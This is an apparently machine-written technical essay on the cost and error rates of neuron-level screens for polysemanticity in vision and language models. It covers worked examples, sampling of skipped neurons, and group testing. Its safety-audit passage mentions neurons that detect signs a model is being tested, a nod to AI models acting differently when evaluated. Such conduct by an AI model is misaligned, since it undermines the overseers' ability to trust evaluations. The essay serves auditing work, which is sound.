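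If d is a one-layer trace, s/d may be close to 1, and a CLIP-based screen can save almost no time. If d is two minutes of DUNE and the screen takes one second, s/d is about 0.008, so the screen saves time as long as it flags fewer than 99% of the neurons. If d is ten minutes of human reading, s/d is even smaller, and the share of time saved depends almost entirely on f.

Dreyer and colleagues judged "a few hundred" of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer to be clearly polysemantic. If we take that as 300, the flagged fraction f is about 0.15, and a perfect screen saves up to 85% of the deep analysis. Reading only the flagged neurons then takes 50 hours instead of 341.

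A screen saves little when it flags most neurons. In one configuration on DINOv2, DUNE split 673 of the 768 neurons. A perfect screen would have flagged only those, so f is 0.88 and the screen saves at most 12%. The run that took 26–30 hours used more positions per neuron and made about twice as many subunits, so it may well have split even more neurons. If it split the same share, a perfect screen would save about three and a half hours of GPU time, which is hardly worth building a screen for.

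### Why the flagged fraction varies

The ResNet-50 figure is a rough count, so these two cases don't show that DINOv2 is six times as polysemantic. If the true share of polysemantic neurons in ResNet-50 is nearer the 60% in the same paper's tiny random sample, the saving in the first case falls from 85% to 40%.

The DINOv2 figure depends on DUNE's minimum cluster size of 1,000, which is 1.7% of 60,000 positions but 0.25% of 400,000. Bağcı and colleagues also varied the settings by model. They used 60,000 to 500,000 positions for image models, and for the language models they lowered the minimum cluster size to 250 and used a different rule for selecting clusters.

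Methods with an explicit threshold have the same problem. If Hesse and colleagues had set their threshold at 0.45 instead of 0.5, the channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflower would no longer count as polysemantic.

The units and the training also differ. The DINOv2 "neurons" are entries of an MLP's output, and only ResNet-50 was trained with labels.

Measuring f is therefore safer than taking it from a paper. One could run the deep analysis on 50 random neurons before building a screen. If 44 of them need splitting, there is little point in screening. If seven do, a good screen is worth having, and the 50 results can also be used to roughly estimate its accuracy.

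### A two-stage example with errors

So far we have assumed that the screen makes no mistakes. Nobody has measured the error rates of the Polysemanticity Index, whose rankings are also unstable, so the rates here are invented. Suppose a screen flags 80% of the polysemantic neurons (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 90% of the others (its specificity). Suppose also that 300 of the ResNet neurons and 673 of the DINOv2 neurons are polysemantic.

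| | ResNet-50 layer | DINOv2 layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2,048 | 768 |
| Polysemantic neurons | 300 | 673 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 538 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 10 |
| Polysemantic but missed | 60 | 135 |
| Correctly skipped | 1,573 | 85 |
| Deep analysis avoided | 80% | 29% |
| Polysemantic share of skipped neurons | 4% | 61% |

In the ResNet layer, the second stage covers 415 neurons and takes 69 hours at ten minutes each. About 29 of those hours are wasted on neurons with one meaning, but the total is still far below 341 hours. The screen misses 60 polysemantic neurons, a fifth of all the polysemantic neurons in the layer.

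In the DINOv2 layer, the same screen seems to save 29% of the work, more than twice what a perfect screen could save, but it does this by skipping 135 neurons that needed the analysis. Comparing screens by time saved alone would therefore favor the worse one.

Lowering the cutoff reduces misses. If sensitivity rose to 95% and specificity fell to 70%, the screen would miss only 15 of the 300 ResNet neurons, but it would flag 809 neurons in total. Finding the extra 45 would take 394 more analyses, or about nine for each extra neuron.

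Real errors may also be less random than these. A screen that uses only the strongest examples will tend to miss the same kind of neuron every time, such as Foote's neuron with one common behaviour and one rare one.

### Using the one-layer trace as the screen

One-layer contributions take little compute, so they are a sensible first pass. One could compute them for every neuron on 100 examples, measure how far apart the clusters are, and save the deeper tracing, interventions and reading for neurons whose clusters are well separated. Dreyer and colleagues chose some of their examples this way.

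This kind of screen makes different mistakes from one based on CLIP. It may handle PURE's apparent triangle detector better, but it would wrongly flag a neuron that detects one thing in two ways and miss a neuron whose two meanings share inputs. Running both screens and examining the neurons where their results differ would be more informative than using either alone, and would still take little compute.

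To explain one behaviour, it makes more sense to screen neurons for relevance than for polysemanticity. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to account for subject–verb agreement. Selecting the relevant neurons first removes over 99.9% of the total, regardless of how many are polysemantic.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, apply this idea to transcoder features. They use gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the model's answer, keep a fixed number per prompt, and only then have a language model describe them. When they kept 50 features, ranking by activation alone preserved the model's predictions worst in all four combinations of task and model they tested.

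On a task where Llama 3.2 1B has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, 50 features chosen by Chen and colleagues' best ranking recovered only 30% of the model's preference for the right name, and 200 recovered 43%. Some features have little effect alone but matter in combination, so a method that scores them one at a time will miss them. Chen and colleagues therefore tested features near the cutoff in pairs with features they had already kept. With this step, 50 features did about as well as 75 had without it, leaving a third fewer features to describe.

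### When misses matter

Someone who wants a few clear examples for a paper, or some test cases for a new splitting method, can ignore the polysemantic neurons that the screen misses. In the ResNet example, 58% of flagged neurons are polysemantic, compared with 15% of all neurons, so finding ten takes about 17 analyses with the screen and 68 without it. The screen finds unusually clear cases, though, so they shouldn't be used to estimate how well a splitting method works in general.

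A screen that misses some polysemantic neurons can also be used to survey how common they are, as long as someone measures how many it misses. The raw count would be too high, because the screen flags 415 neurons and only 300 are polysemantic. But a survey may not need a screen. Analysing 200 random neurons would take 33 hours and estimate the share that are polysemantic to within about five percentage points, without assuming anything about a screen's accuracy.

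Missed neurons matter much more in a safety audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether anything in a layer responds to signs that the model is being tested, and three neurons do so as a second meaning. A screen with 80% sensitivity has only a 51% chance of flagging all three. A screen based on top examples is also likely to miss a rare second meaning, which may be the one the auditor cares about most.

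### Checking some of the skipped neurons

Anyone who relies on a screen should also run the deep analysis on a random sample of the neurons it didn't flag. Otherwise the second stage can reveal the screen's false alarms but not its misses, and the screen will seem more accurate than it is.

In the ResNet example, 60 of the 1,633 skipped neurons are polysemantic. A sample of 100 would contain three or four of them on average, with only about a 2% chance of containing none. Checking the sample takes 17 hours, which brings the total to about 86 hours. If the sample contained none, one could be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the skipped neurons, or roughly 50, were polysemantic.

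That is good enough for a survey, but not for finding a single dangerous neuron. If only one of the 1,633 were dangerous, a sample of 100 would have a 6% chance of including it.

Testing neurons in groups can help check what a first pass missed. *AtP* (2024) uses group testing to check a different kind of screen, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component of a language model affects its behaviour. The researchers set aside the components with large estimated effects, then replace the activations of random subsets of the rest and measure how the model's behaviour changes. This gives a statistical bound on the size of any effects the screen missed, with far less computation than testing every component separately.

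An auditor could test the neurons skipped in the first pass in groups, replacing the activations of a few hundred at a time and checking whether the behaviour in question changes. Opposite effects can cancel within a group, so the auditor should choose groups at random and repeat the test with different ones. The test texts also have to include whatever triggers the behaviour. If a neuron's second meaning never occurs in them, neither the group test nor the first pass will detect it.
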